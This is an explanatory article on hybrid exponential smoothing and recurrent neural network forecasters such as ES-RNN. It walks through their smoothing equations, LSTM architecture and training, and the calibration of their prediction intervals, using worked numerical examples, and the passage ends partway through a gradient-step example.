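# Hybrid exponential smoothing and recurrent neural network forecasters, and the calibration of their prediction intervals

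## Exponential smoothing, recurrent networks and prediction intervals

Hybrid exponential smoothing and recurrent neural network forecasters combine two techniques in one model and fit both at the same time. Exponential smoothing, a statistical method from the 1950s, summarises a sequence of measurements with a running average that gives more weight to recent values. A recurrent neural network is a machine learning model that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 forecasting competition in 2018 with ES-RNN, the best-known hybrid. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives its equations and training details.

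M4 covered 100,000 series, and its organisers asked for both point forecasts and prediction intervals. A point forecast is a single number for each future date, while a prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, in this case 95%. A forecaster can produce accurate point forecasts and still draw intervals so narrow that the actual values often fall outside them. Researchers have published far more about the point forecasts of hybrids than about their intervals, and evidence about the point forecasts should not be treated as evidence about the intervals.

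### Exponential smoothing

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal steps, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly demand for electricity. The horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. In M4, the horizon was six steps for yearly series, 18 for monthly series and 48 for hourly series. December's sales are easier to forecast in November than in January, so Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, insists on stating both the date of the forecast and its horizon.

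Simple exponential smoothing, which Robert Goodell Brown proposed in 1956, tracks one quantity, the level l. Each new observation y pulls the level part of the way towards itself:

lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

The smoothing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + α(yₜ − lₜ₋₁). Here lₜ₋₁ is the old forecast, yₜ − lₜ₋₁ is its error, and the new forecast lₜ is the old one plus a fraction α of that error.

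Suppose the level is 100 and α is 0.2. The next observation is 110, which is 10 above the forecast, so the level rises by 2 to 102. The observation after that is 107, 5 above the forecast, so the level rises by 1 to 103. Then comes 98, 5 below the forecast, and the level falls by 1 to 102. The forecast for every future step is now 102, because the method has no trend or seasonal component.

That last level expands to 0.2 × 98 + 0.16 × 107 + 0.128 × 110 + 0.512 × 100. The weights on past observations shrink by the same factor at each step back, which is why the smoothing is called exponential. After three observations, the starting level has more than half of the total weight, so the choice of starting value and α matters a lot for a short series.

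Charles Holt added a trend in 1957. His method keeps a second running average, of recent changes in the level, and adds this slope to the forecast once for each step ahead. Peter Winters added seasonality in 1960. In the multiplicative version, each season has a factor, such as 1.2 for a quarter that runs 20% above the level. With a level of 200, a slope of 2 and a factor of 1.2, the forecast for the next step is (200 + 2) × 1.2 = 242.4. When the actual figure arrives, the method divides it by the seasonal factor before updating the level, so that a busy Christmas quarter is not counted as growth. It also updates the seasonal factors by smoothing. ES-RNN uses these equations without Holt's slope.

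Statisticians later organised the many variants of exponential smoothing into a family called ETS, named for its three components of error, trend and seasonality. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) explain in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* that software fits the coefficients and starting values to one series at a time by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. The usual models assume normally distributed errors and offer linear or exponential growth, with a damped trend as the only compromise. They cite the quarterly revenue of Amazon Web Services, which grew faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential curve, so ETS forecasts were too low with a linear trend and too high with an exponential one.

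### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a set of examples. The simplest kind, a feed-forward network, takes a window of recent values and returns a forecast, treating each window separately. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step using the current input and the previous state.

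*Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) explains why basic recurrent networks struggle with long sequences. Training traces each forecast error back through every step that contributed to it. Over many steps, the signal used to correct the network tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, so the network fails to learn long-range patterns.

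Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory cell of 1997, the LSTM, addresses the problem with a second memory, the cell state C. In the version that is now standard, which differs a little from the original, three gates control this memory. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, which the cell computes afresh from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f scales the old cell state, the input gate i scales a candidate C̃ for new content, and the output gate o decides how much of the result the cell passes on as its hidden state h:

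Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(Cₜ)

Here tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For example, if a cell stores a single number, with an old cell state of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2 and a candidate of −0.5, the new cell state is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.62. With an output gate of 0.5, the cell outputs 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28. In a forecasting network, a final layer of weights turns these outputs into one prediction for each step of the horizon.

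An LSTM updates its cell state with an equation of the same form as simple exponential smoothing. If the forget gate is fixed at 1 − α, the input gate is fixed at α, and the observation replaces the candidate, the update becomes the smoothing equation for the level. Smoothing keeps the same share of the previous level at every step, while an LSTM can hold a value for fifty steps and then drop it when the input changes. This flexibility requires many more parameters. A cell with a state of 40 numbers, the size Smyl used for quarterly series, has 6,400 weights on its previous hidden state alone, while a quarterly series fifteen years long has 60 values.

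### One model per series, or one model for all

Training on many series together resolves that mismatch. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, call a method local if it fits a separate forecasting function to each series, and global if it fits a single function to the whole set. ETS is local. A global recurrent network uses one set of weights for all series, but it keeps a separate state for each and forecasts each series from its own past. Sharing weights does not imply that the series influence one another.

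Local methods work poorly on small samples, because even a simple model fits the noise unless forecasters restrict it by hand, for instance by imposing a seasonal pattern. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on simulated data, where they knew the process behind every series. In one experiment, all the series followed the same seasonal process. On series of 24 points, a local linear model that used the last twelve values made errors 58% larger than those of the best method, a global feed-forward network. On longer series from the same process, its errors were about 2% larger than the best method's. The study evaluated point forecasts, not prediction intervals.

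Global methods can be less accurate than local ones when the series differ. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave each series its own coefficients in a simple linear process, and enough data to estimate them, local linear models were the most accurate and the recurrent network was about 5% worse. Those local models, however, had the same linear form as the process that generated the data. On series from a chaotic, nonlinear process, global networks and tree-based models beat the local linear model even when every series had different coefficients, so dissimilar series do not always call for local models.

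Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that for any set of local forecasts, even for unrelated series, there is one global function that reproduces them. If two series have different histories, the function can map each history to its own forecast. If the histories are identical, a local method would have given them identical forecasts anyway. The proof requires a function that sees the whole history, and it shows that such a function exists but not how to find it. They also point out that a local method must fit another set of parameters for every further series, while a global model stays the same size, which favours global methods in practice. On a moderately large set, fitting a separate exponential smoothing model to each series can be a more complex procedure than fitting one deep network with thousands of weights.

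Differences in scale and seasonality between series remain practical obstacles. Small inputs have little effect on a network's weights during training, so a series in the tens would have little influence beside one in the millions. Hewamalage and colleagues found that recurrent networks can model seasonality directly when the series share a seasonal pattern, and recommend removing it beforehand when they do not. Modelling it directly was difficult in M4 because the series came from many sources and had no dates attached, so a network could not tell January from July. Even after careful preparation, results were often disappointing. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) write in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series "average their responses too much".

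In ES-RNN, smoothing equations with parameters specific to each series model its level and seasonal pattern, and a neural network with parameters shared across all series extrapolates what is left.

### What a prediction interval promises

Chatfield distinguishes prediction intervals, which concern a future value that is still random when the forecaster sets the range, from confidence intervals, which concern a fixed but unknown quantity such as the true average of a population. A prediction interval's nominal level is the stated probability that it will contain the future value. The interval's two ends are usually quantiles. A 95% interval normally runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, which is the value that the outcome should fall below 97.5% of the time.

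Exponential smoothing has a textbook formula for prediction intervals. If the one-step errors are uncorrelated and have standard deviation σ, the error h steps ahead has variance σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²], and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of that variance on either side of the point forecast. In the earlier example, the forecast is 102 and α = 0.2. If σ is 5, the interval is 102 ± 9.8 for the next step and 102 ± 12.7 for eighteen steps ahead.

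This calculation assumes that the model is correct and will remain so, that its parameters are known, and that errors follow a normal distribution. Real series seldom meet these assumptions. Chatfield reports that such intervals tend to be too narrow, and attributes this mainly to uncertainty about which model is correct and to changes in the world after the model is fitted. Estimating the parameters adds a smaller error, which may matter with fewer than about 50 observations. Chatfield also warns that each interval applies only to a single date. A forecaster with twelve monthly 95% intervals should not expect all of them to contain the actual values. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one in the year would be 46%.

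Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the intervals. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a set of 95% intervals is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Calibrated intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts and, unlike calibration, does not depend on the outcomes.

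Average coverage can mislead even when it equals the nominal level. Suppose a company forecasts demand for 1,000 products with 95% intervals. The intervals contain the actual value 90% of the time for 500 products and always for the other 500. Average coverage is exactly 95%, but no single product has 95% coverage. Managers of the first 500 products run out of stock or overstock twice as often as the forecasts led them to expect, while managers of the rest pay for safety margins they do not need. This problem can be detected by measuring conditional coverage, which is coverage within a given group or under given circumstances.

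The same thing can happen within a single series. Gneiting and colleagues consider weather whose expected value μ changes daily, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the outcome is normally distributed around μ with variance 1. A forecaster who ignores the day's conditions and always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, is calibrated on average. The 95% interval is always ±2.77, which covers the outcome 99% of the time when μ is 0 but only 78% of the time when μ is 2. A forecaster who knew μ could use the narrower interval μ ± 1.96 and get 95% coverage whatever the value of μ.

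### From LGT to ES-RNN

ES-RNN grew out of statistical models that did come with a full account of their uncertainty. By the middle of 2016 Smyl and several collaborators had built extensions of the Holt and Holt-Winters methods, which they called LGT, for "local and global trend". (The words have another sense here. Both trends belong to one series: the local trend follows recent changes, while the coefficients of the global trend stay fixed over the whole series. LGT is a local method in the sense of the earlier discussion.) The forecast for the next step is

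lₜ + γlₜ^ρ + λbₜ

where b is Holt's slope and γ, ρ and λ are parameters. With ρ near 0 the middle term adds a constant amount at each step, which gives a straight line. With ρ near 1 it adds a constant percentage, which gives exponential growth, and values in between cover cases like the cloud revenue. A seasonal variant, SGT, replaces the slope with seasonal factors. The errors follow a Student t-distribution, which allows more extreme values than the normal, and their size can grow with the level.

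Smyl and his co-authors fit these models by Bayesian simulation, which gives a sample of plausible values for every parameter instead of one best estimate. They then simulate about 5,000 possible futures and take the interval from the quantiles of these futures, so uncertainty about the parameters widens the interval, as it should. They tested the models on the 3,003 series of M3, an earlier competition, and obtained the following coverage, in per cent, for intervals with nominal levels of 90% and 98%.

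| M3 series | ETS, 90% | LGT/SGT, 90% | ETS, 98% | LGT/SGT, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79.2 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| Quarterly | 81.5 | 78.4 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Monthly | 87.1 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Other | 88.4 | 92.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| All | 85.4 | 85.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Almost every coverage figure is below its nominal level, much as Chatfield would have predicted. At the 90% level, LGT and ETS have nearly equal total coverage, but LGT is much better on yearly series and somewhat worse on quarterly ones. Monthly series supply about 69% of the forecast values, so the bottom row mostly reflects them. LGT had better interval scores than ETS in every category. The interval score accounts for the width of the intervals and the size of the misses as well as coverage.

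Smyl was also building neural networks for the same M3 data. They beat the classical statistical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones, and the LGT models were more accurate than the networks in every category. Software brought the two lines of work together. Stan, the program behind LGT, and DyNet, a neural network library, both perform automatic differentiation, which calculates how much the forecast error would change if a parameter changed slightly. Programs use this to improve the parameter step by step. The method records every operation between the parameter and the error, whether a matrix multiplication inside a network or a division by a seasonal factor, and applies the chain rule of calculus to the record. A single forecast error can therefore be used to adjust the smoothing coefficients, the seasonal factors and the network's weights together. DyNet also rebuilds its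 record for each series, so each series can have its own coefficients alongside the shared weights. Smyl saw that this made it possible to move LGT's treatment of seasonality into a neural network.

ES-RNN keeps the exponential smoothing equations for level and season but does not specify an error distribution. An LGT model does specify how outcomes scatter around the forecast, and its intervals follow from that distribution. For ES-RNN, Smyl instead trained separate networks to output the lower and upper bounds directly, so the reliability of these bounds depends on training and has to be tested on new data. Can a user trust the intervals from such a hybrid for a particular series as well as on average?

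## How the smoothing equations prepare each series

For each series, the smoothing equations estimate a level and seasonal factors. The program divides the series by both, which puts all the series on a similar scale for the shared network. It then multiplies the network's output by the same quantities to get a forecast.

Forecasters commonly adjust a series for seasonality before they train a network on it. Smyl objects that this adjustment tends to be least reliable near the end of the series, the part that matters most for the forecast, and that statisticians did not design it to produce good inputs for a network. Smyl's earlier networks for the M3 data used a standard adjustment procedure, which Smyl blames for their failure on monthly series. In ES-RNN the adjustment is part of the model, so training can improve it.

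### The update equations

Yearly series have no seasonal cycle, so ES-RNN applies simple exponential smoothing to them:

lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

Quarterly, monthly and weekly series have one cycle, of length k = 4, 12 or 52. The observation yₜ, divided by its seasonal factor sₜ, updates the level. Divided by the new level, it updates the factor for the same season one cycle later:

lₜ = αyₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

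sₜ₊ₖ = βyₜ/lₜ + (1 − β)sₜ

Hourly series have two cycles, a day of k = 24 hours and a week of m = 168 hours, with a second set of factors u for the week:

lₜ = αyₜ/(sₜuₜ) + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

sₜ₊ₖ = βyₜ/(lₜuₜ) + (1 − β)sₜ

uₜ₊ₘ = γyₜ/(lₜsₜ) + (1 − γ)uₜ

Each equation divides the observation by every component except the one it updates, then averages the result with the old estimate. (Smyl describes the daily series as non-seasonal but gives them a seven-day cycle in the table of settings.)

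For each series, training fits the smoothing coefficients and, as starting values, the seasonal factors of the first cycle. A quarterly series therefore has six local parameters, a monthly one 14 and an hourly one 195. *Fast ES-RNN* (Redd, Khin and Marini, 2019), which presents a version of the model for graphics processors, gives the total number of local parameters as N × (2 + S) for N series with S seasons each. For M4's 48,000 monthly series, that is 672,000.

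Smoothing coefficients have to stay between 0 and 1, and seasonal factors have to be positive, but gradient training can push a parameter to any value. Smyl therefore trains an unrestricted number p for each quantity and transforms it into the allowed range. Smoothing coefficients use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. Starting seasonal factors use the exponential function, eᵖ, which turns 0 into 1 and 0.18 into 1.2. Later seasonal factors don't need a transformation because the M4 data are all positive, so each later factor is a weighted average of positive numbers.

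### One quarterly step

Take a quarterly series with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. The previous level is 90, the seasonal factor for this quarter is 1.2, and the new observation is 120. The updates are

lₜ = 0.5 × 120/1.2 + 0.5 × 90 = 95

sₜ₊₄ = 0.3 × 120/95 + 0.7 × 1.2 ≈ 1.219

After seasonal adjustment the new value is 100, 10 above the old level, so the level rises by half the difference, to 95. The observation is 1.263 times the new level, which is higher than the seasonal factor of 1.2, so the factor for the same quarter next year rises slightly.

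Next the program prepares the network's input, a window of recent values that covers at least one full cycle. It divides every value in the window by the latest level and by that value's own seasonal factor, and takes the natural logarithm:

xᵢ = log(yᵢ/(lₜsᵢ))

Suppose the level is 95 and the window holds four quarters, whose values after seasonal adjustment are 86, 90, 93 and 100. Dividing by the level and taking logarithms gives −0.100, −0.054, −0.021 and 0.051. The last input is 0.051 because the newest value is about 5% above the level. A series a thousand times larger with the same pattern would produce the same four inputs. During training, the program transforms the values to be forecast in the same way, using the same level.

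To produce a forecast, the program reverses these steps. If the network's output for the next quarter is 0.04 and that quarter's seasonal factor is 0.9, the forecast is

ŷₜ₊₁ = exp(0.04) × 95 × 0.9 ≈ 89

The forecast would have been 85.5 with an output of zero, so the network has raised it by about 4%. The network returns outputs for all eight quarters of the M4 horizon at once. The forecast for each quarter uses the same level of 95 and that quarter's seasonal factor. The smoothing equations supply factors for only the next four quarters, so the forecast uses each factor twice.

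Interval bounds go through the same reverse step. If the outputs for the two bounds were −0.06 and 0.14, the interval would run from 80.5 to 98.3. Its width is proportional to the level and the seasonal factor, so a busy quarter automatically gets a wider interval than a quiet one. But an error in either quantity shifts both bounds by the same proportion. If the factor of 0.9 is 5% too high, both bounds are 5% too high, unless the network's outputs happen to compensate. The equations give a single value for the level and for each factor, with no margin of error. Training can make the bounds wide enough for errors typical of the whole set, but a series with an unusually poor seasonal estimate may still get a misplaced interval.

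### Why the program divides by a moving level

A simpler way to put series on a common scale is to rescale each one so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1. Smyl rejected this, partly because the values to be forecast may lie outside the range of the past values. The method also works poorly for series that change a lot over their lifetime. If a series grows from 10 to 10,000, all values below 1,000 fall in the bottom tenth of the scale, where the inputs are so small that they have little effect on training.

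Rescaling to 0–1 also hides the strength of the trend. Smyl gives the example of two series with the same length and a similar shape, one growing from 100 to 110 and the other from 100 to 200. After rescaling, both run from 0 to 1, so a network cannot distinguish 10% growth from 100% growth. Dividing by a recent level preserves the difference. If the level is close to each series' final value, the first value becomes about log(100/110) = −0.10 in the first series and log(100/200) = −0.69 in the second.

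Smyl added the logarithm to limit the influence of outliers. An observation at ten times the level enters the network as 2.3 instead of 10. The logarithm probably also biased the forecasts upward. They tended to be too high when Smyl tested the models on held-back data, and Smyl suspected the logarithm because the network learned on a logarithmic scale while the competition measured errors on the original one. An adjustment to the training loss countered the bias in the point forecasts.

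When training changes a series' α, every later level in that series changes, and so do the network's inputs and targets. The program therefore prepares each series again in every epoch, or pass through the training data. In *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020) applied the M4 design to monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries. They describe this process as a search for the most suitable representation of each series, alongside the search for good network weights.

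### The network forecasts the trend

The original ES-RNN has no trend equation. Redd and colleagues show what Smyl removed by starting from a full Holt-Winters model in which the trend is a growth ratio b. Its forecast h steps ahead is

ŷₜ₊ₕ = lₜ × bʰ × sₜ₊ₕ

ES-RNN keeps the level and the seasonal factor but replaces bʰ with the exponential of the network's output. With b = 1.04, the statistical model has to forecast cumulative seasonally adjusted growth of 4%, 8.2%, 12.5% and 17% over the next four quarters. The network can return any sequence, such as 4%, 6%, 7% and 7% for a series that is levelling off. Smyl and colleagues saw no particular reason to expect a linear trend, and thought forecasters used the linear form because it made models efficient to fit.

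The smoothing equations in ES-RNN contain a level and a seasonal factor but no trend term. On their own they would forecast no growth, so any rise or fall beyond the seasonal pattern has to come from the network. Writers often describe the smoothing as handling the trend too. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (Lim and Zohren, 2020), a survey, says the model "uses exponential smoothing to capture non-stationary trends" and learns additional effects with the network, although the equations printed a few lines later have no trend term. The description is partly right, since the level rises along with a growing series and dividing by it takes past growth out of the scale of the data.

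The network has to make up for the level's lag as well as predict future growth, because a smoothed level trails a series that keeps growing. If the seasonally adjusted series rises by g at every step, the level settles at g(1 − α)/α below the latest value. With growth of 5 per quarter and α = 0.2, the level is 20 below the latest value and 25 below the next one, so 20 of the 25 the network must predict is lag. With α = 0.5, the lag would be only 5. The network's target therefore depends on the smoothing coefficient, which is a good reason to train the two together.

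### The penalty on an uneven level

Smyl expected the level to be a smooth version of the series, and at first regarded this as a matter of appearance. It turned out to have a substantial effect on accuracy. Smyl therefore added a penalty to the training loss, which starts from the growth of the level between neighbouring points:

dₜ = log(lₜ₊₁/lₜ)

penalty = c × average of (dₜ₊₁ − dₜ)²

The constant c was 50 for monthly series, 80 for quarterly, 100 for weekly and daily, and 10 for hourly. Yearly series had no penalty. Smyl reports that changing c by as much as half would make little difference.

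Smyl's article writes the first formula with the observations y in place of the level l, while Dudek and colleagues compute it on the level. Theirs must be the intended version. Training cannot change the observations, so a penalty computed from them would be a constant and would have no effect. (Their own printed formula omits the square that their text describes. Without it, nearly all the terms cancel, and only the difference between the last and the first growth rate remains.)

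The formula penalises changes in the level's growth rate, although Redd and colleagues describe it more loosely as penalising dramatic changes in the level. A level that goes 100, 110, 121 incurs no penalty because its growth rate is constant. A level that alternates between 100 and 101 hardly moves, but its growth rate keeps switching between positive and negative. With c = 80, this adds about 0.03 to the loss, as much as a forecast error of several per cent.

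A zigzag in the level usually means either that α is too large, so the level follows every observation, or that the seasonal factors fit poorly, so part of the seasonal pattern remains in the adjusted series. The penalty raises the loss in both cases, so training tends to correct them. Smyl believes this helped because smoother inputs led the network to predict the trend rather than fit spurious patterns left over from seasonality. Statisticians often penalize the squared second derivatives of the curve itself, but Smyl feared that this would be too strict for series with occasional large shifts, and so used logarithms of the level instead.

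Smyl, who ran the experiments, thinks it conceivable that ES-RNN would not have won M4 without the penalty, but his article gives no error figures with and without it. Redd and colleagues left the penalty out of their version, but they also dropped every quarterly and monthly series with fewer than 72 values, so their results and Smyl's cover different data. Their average percentage error was higher than Smyl's on quarterly series (10.1 against 9.7) and lower on monthly ones (10.8 against 12.1). These figures are for point forecasts. Smyl also used the penalty in the interval models but did not report how it affected coverage.

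### Why the smoothing coefficients needed a larger learning rate

ES-RNN did less well on daily and weekly series than on the others. Smyl had concentrated on the yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which made up 95% of the competition, but later work confirmed that the problem was real. Smyl then tracked the smoothing coefficients across epochs and found that they were still moving toward better values when training stopped.

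The learning rate controls how far training moves a parameter at each update. The competition version used one rate for both the smoothing coefficients and the network's weights. Smyl then gave the coefficients a separate rate three times as large. With this change, the coefficients moved quickly and settled in the late epochs, and accuracy on daily and weekly data rose to match the best benchmarks.

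Smyl's explanation is that gradient descent did not push the coefficients hard enough. This is probably because a smoothing coefficient learns only from its own series, while every series helps train the shared weights. The sigmoid also flattens towards its ends, so a coefficient whose best value is close to 0 or 1 takes a long time to reach it. Near α = 0.5, a small change in the underlying number moves α by a quarter as much, while near α = 0.97 it moves α by only 3% as much. In a much later hybrid for hourly electricity demand, Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues went further and multiplied the learning rate of the parameters specific to each series by 30 (*Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*, 2024).

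### Coefficients that change at every step

In the original ES-RNN, training chooses one α and one β for each series, and they apply from its first observation to its last. A series that is calm for years and then turns erratic has to make do with a compromise. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021), in *ES-dRNN*, a hybrid that forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity demand, removed this restriction. Besides its forecasts, their network outputs two corrections, Δα and Δβ, which set the smoothing coefficients for the next step:

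αₜ₊₁ = sigmoid(A + Δαₜ)

βₜ₊₁ = sigmoid(B + Δβₜ)

A and B are fixed starting values, the same for all countries, and a step is one day. Each correction applies to A or B, not to the previous coefficient, so corrections do not accumulate, and a correction of zero returns the coefficient to its starting value. The coefficients differ between countries only because the shared network computes different corrections from different inputs.

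Smyl and colleagues chose A = −3.5 and B = 0.3 after watching which way the network moved the coefficients in early runs. These values give α = 0.03 and β = 0.57. The level of demand is quite stable from hour to hour, so a small α suits it. With α = 0.03, an observation loses half its weight in the level after about a day. The weekly pattern changes more, and with β = 0.57, the latest week makes up more than half of each new seasonal factor.

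The corrections could help on public holidays. Suppose the factor for 9 a.m. on Mondays is 1.1, and on a holiday Monday demand at that hour is 0.77 times the level. With β fixed at 0.57, the factor for the following Monday would drop to 0.91, and the forecast for that ordinary working day would be far too low. The network receives the date of the day it is forecasting, so it could learn to output a Δβ of −2 for holidays. That would reduce β to 0.15, and the factor would fall only to 1.05.

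It is hard to tell how much the changing coefficients contribute to accuracy. A single ES-dRNN had an average percentage error of 2.36% for 35 European countries in 2018, compared with 3.11% for exponential smoothing and 2.76% for an LSTM. But ES-dRNN also has a new type of recurrent cell and calendar inputs, which could explain some of the difference. These figures do not measure the calibration of its prediction intervals.

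The preparation of the data changed as well. ES-dRNN uses one set of 168 hourly factors for the whole week, which includes the daily pattern, so it does not need a second cycle. It divides the values by the average of the past week instead of by the last level:

xᵢ = log(yᵢ/(ȳₜsᵢ))

Here ȳₜ is the average of the 168 hours in the input window. Since the window contains every hour of the week once, the average is free of the weekly pattern. The reverse step multiplies by ȳₜ and the seasonal factor. The level is now used only to update the seasonal factors, and the published loss function does not penalize an uneven level.

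The smoothing equations need at least two full cycles to stabilise, so the program runs them for three weeks at the start of each training sequence before counting errors. In testing, this warm-up lasts 13 weeks.

Later hybrids for electricity demand kept the formula for the coefficients. *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, by Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, changed the recurrent network but not the smoothing. The 2024 model of Smyl and colleagues extends the horizon to 48 hours and again lets the network correct both coefficients every day. Its table of settings gives the starting value for α as 3.5, which would mean a coefficient of 0.97 and a level that follows almost every hourly fluctuation. Given the −3.5 in ES-dRNN and the reasons for it, the table is probably missing a minus sign.

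## How one recurrent network is trained across many series

The smoothing equations put all the series on a common scale, so one network can learn from thousands of them. M4 had series of six frequencies, from yearly to hourly. For each frequency, Smyl trained one set of networks for point forecasts and another, with nearly the same structure, for interval bounds.

### From input window to forecast

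The program moves a pair of adjacent windows along each series, one observation at a time. The input window holds recent values, and the output window holds the values to forecast, so the output window is as long as the horizon. Suppose a quarterly series has 60 values and each window covers eight quarters. The first pair covers quarters 1–8 and 9–16, the next covers 2–9 and 10–17, and the last covers 45–52 and 53–60. The series supplies 45 training examples, or 37 if the final eight values are kept back for testing.

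Many recurrent networks receive a single value at each step. Smyl found that a whole window worked better because it gives the network the immediate history directly. The network also receives six numbers that mark the domain of the series, with a 1 for its own domain, such as finance, and a 0 for each of the others. A longer window would have allowed more elaborate inputs, such as the strength of the seasonal pattern, but many M4 series were too short for that. Some monthly series, however, went back more than 300 years. For the point forecasts, Smyl kept only the latest 272 months of these series, since keeping more did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

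At each step the input passes through a stack of LSTM layers. A standard LSTM takes its earlier state from the previous step, while a dilated LSTM takes it from k steps back, where k is the dilation. Smyl writes the quarterly network as (1,2)–(4,8), which means two blocks of two layers with these dilations. At step 20 it works as follows:

1. The first layer combines the input window with its own state from step 19 and outputs 40 numbers.
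2. The second layer combines these 40 numbers with its own state from step 18.
3. The third layer combines the second layer's output with its own state from step 16, one year back.
4. The fourth layer combines the third layer's output with its own state from step 12, two years back.
5. A shortcut adds the second layer's output to the fourth layer's output.
6. A final linear layer turns the 40 sums into eight outputs, one for each quarter of the horizon.

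Each output is a weighted sum of 40 numbers plus a constant, so the final layer has 8 × 41 = 328 weights. An interval network has 16 outputs, a lower and an upper bound for each quarter.

Dilation shortens the path between distant steps. In the fourth layer, the state at step 20 comes from step 12, which came from step 4. Going back 40 quarters takes five updates instead of 40, so the training signal is less likely to fade. The drawback is that steps 19 and 20 belong to separate chains within that layer, but the lower layers, with dilations of 1 and 2, connect neighbouring quarters. The shortcut gives the training signal a route around the second block, which only has to learn an adjustment to the first block's output.

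| M4 series | Season | Horizon | Dilations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | none | 6 | 1, 6 (with attention) |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| Weekly | 52 | 13 | 1, 52 (with attention) |
| Daily | 7 | 14 | 1, 3, 7, 14 |
| Hourly | 24 and 168 | 48 | 1, 4, 24, 168 |

Smyl believed that for seasonal data one dilation should equal the length of the season and another should be close to the forecast horizon. Smyl made the remaining choices by backtesting, or forecasting values held back from the end of each series, and thinks the choices probably fit the backtests too closely. For instance, the monthly network has shortcuts around individual layers, but Smyl writes that the simpler design (1,3)–(6,12) would almost certainly have worked well too.

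Networks without dilation did slightly worse in Smyl's tests, and non-recurrent networks did worse still, though the article gives no figures. But recurrence alone is not enough for accurate forecasts. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared methods on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series. ES-RNN ranked first, with average percentage errors of 15.7 on the monthly series and 10.5 on the quarterly series. A plain recurrent network ranked twelfth on both, with errors of 32.0 and 17.6. The comparison covers point forecasts and cannot separate the effect of the dilations from that of the smoothing equations or the averaging of many models.

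### Attention over past states

In the yearly and weekly networks, the upper layer uses a weighted average of several past states instead of a single one, a technique known as attention. The weekly layer averages its last 52 states. A small network inside the cell calculates the weights from the current input and the latest state, so they change from week to week. Before Christmas, for example, most of the weight could go to states from about a year ago, and in March to those from the last few weeks. Attention slowed the calculations considerably, and Smyl reports that it only occasionally appeared to be the best option.

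The hybrids for electricity demand have a different cell, which always uses both a recent and a distant state. In ES-dRNN, Smyl and colleagues compute the cell state as

Cₜ = uₜ(fₜCₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Cₜ₋ₖ) + (1 − uₜ)C̃ₜ

where the gate f mixes the recent state with the one from k steps back, and the gate u mixes the result with the new candidate C̃. Suppose yesterday's state is 0.8, last week's is 0.2, and f is 0.25. The mixture is 0.35. With u = 0.9 and a candidate of −0.5, the new state is 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.265. One step is a day in this model, so the layer with a dilation of 7 always has access to its state on the same weekday of the previous week. The other two layers have dilations of 2 and 4. Longer dilations of 11 and 14 gave worse results, as Smyl and colleagues expected with a horizon of only one day.

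In the next version of that model, "attention" means weighting the inputs of the current step, such as individual hours of the past week, rather than past states. Smyl and colleagues combine two of these cells. The lower cell outputs a number m for each component of the input, and the program multiplies the component by eᵐ before it enters the upper cell. An m of 0 leaves the component unchanged, while an m of −2 reduces it to 14% of its size.

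### What one gradient step changes

Smyl divides the quantities in ES-RNN into three groups. The smoothing coefficients and starting seasonal factors are specific to each series and stay constant along it. The level, the current seasonal factors and the network's state are also specific to each series, but change at every step. The network's weights are the same for all series and all steps. Training adjusts the smoothing coefficients, the starting seasonal factors and the weights, and the equations then determine the level, the current seasonal factors and the state.

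In the quarterly example, the previous level was 90, the new value after seasonal adjustment is 100, and α is 0.5, so the new level is 95. With a network output of 0.04, the seasonally adjusted forecast for the next quarter is 95 × e⁰·⁰⁴ ≈ 98.9. The actual figure is 101, so the forecast was about 2% too low.

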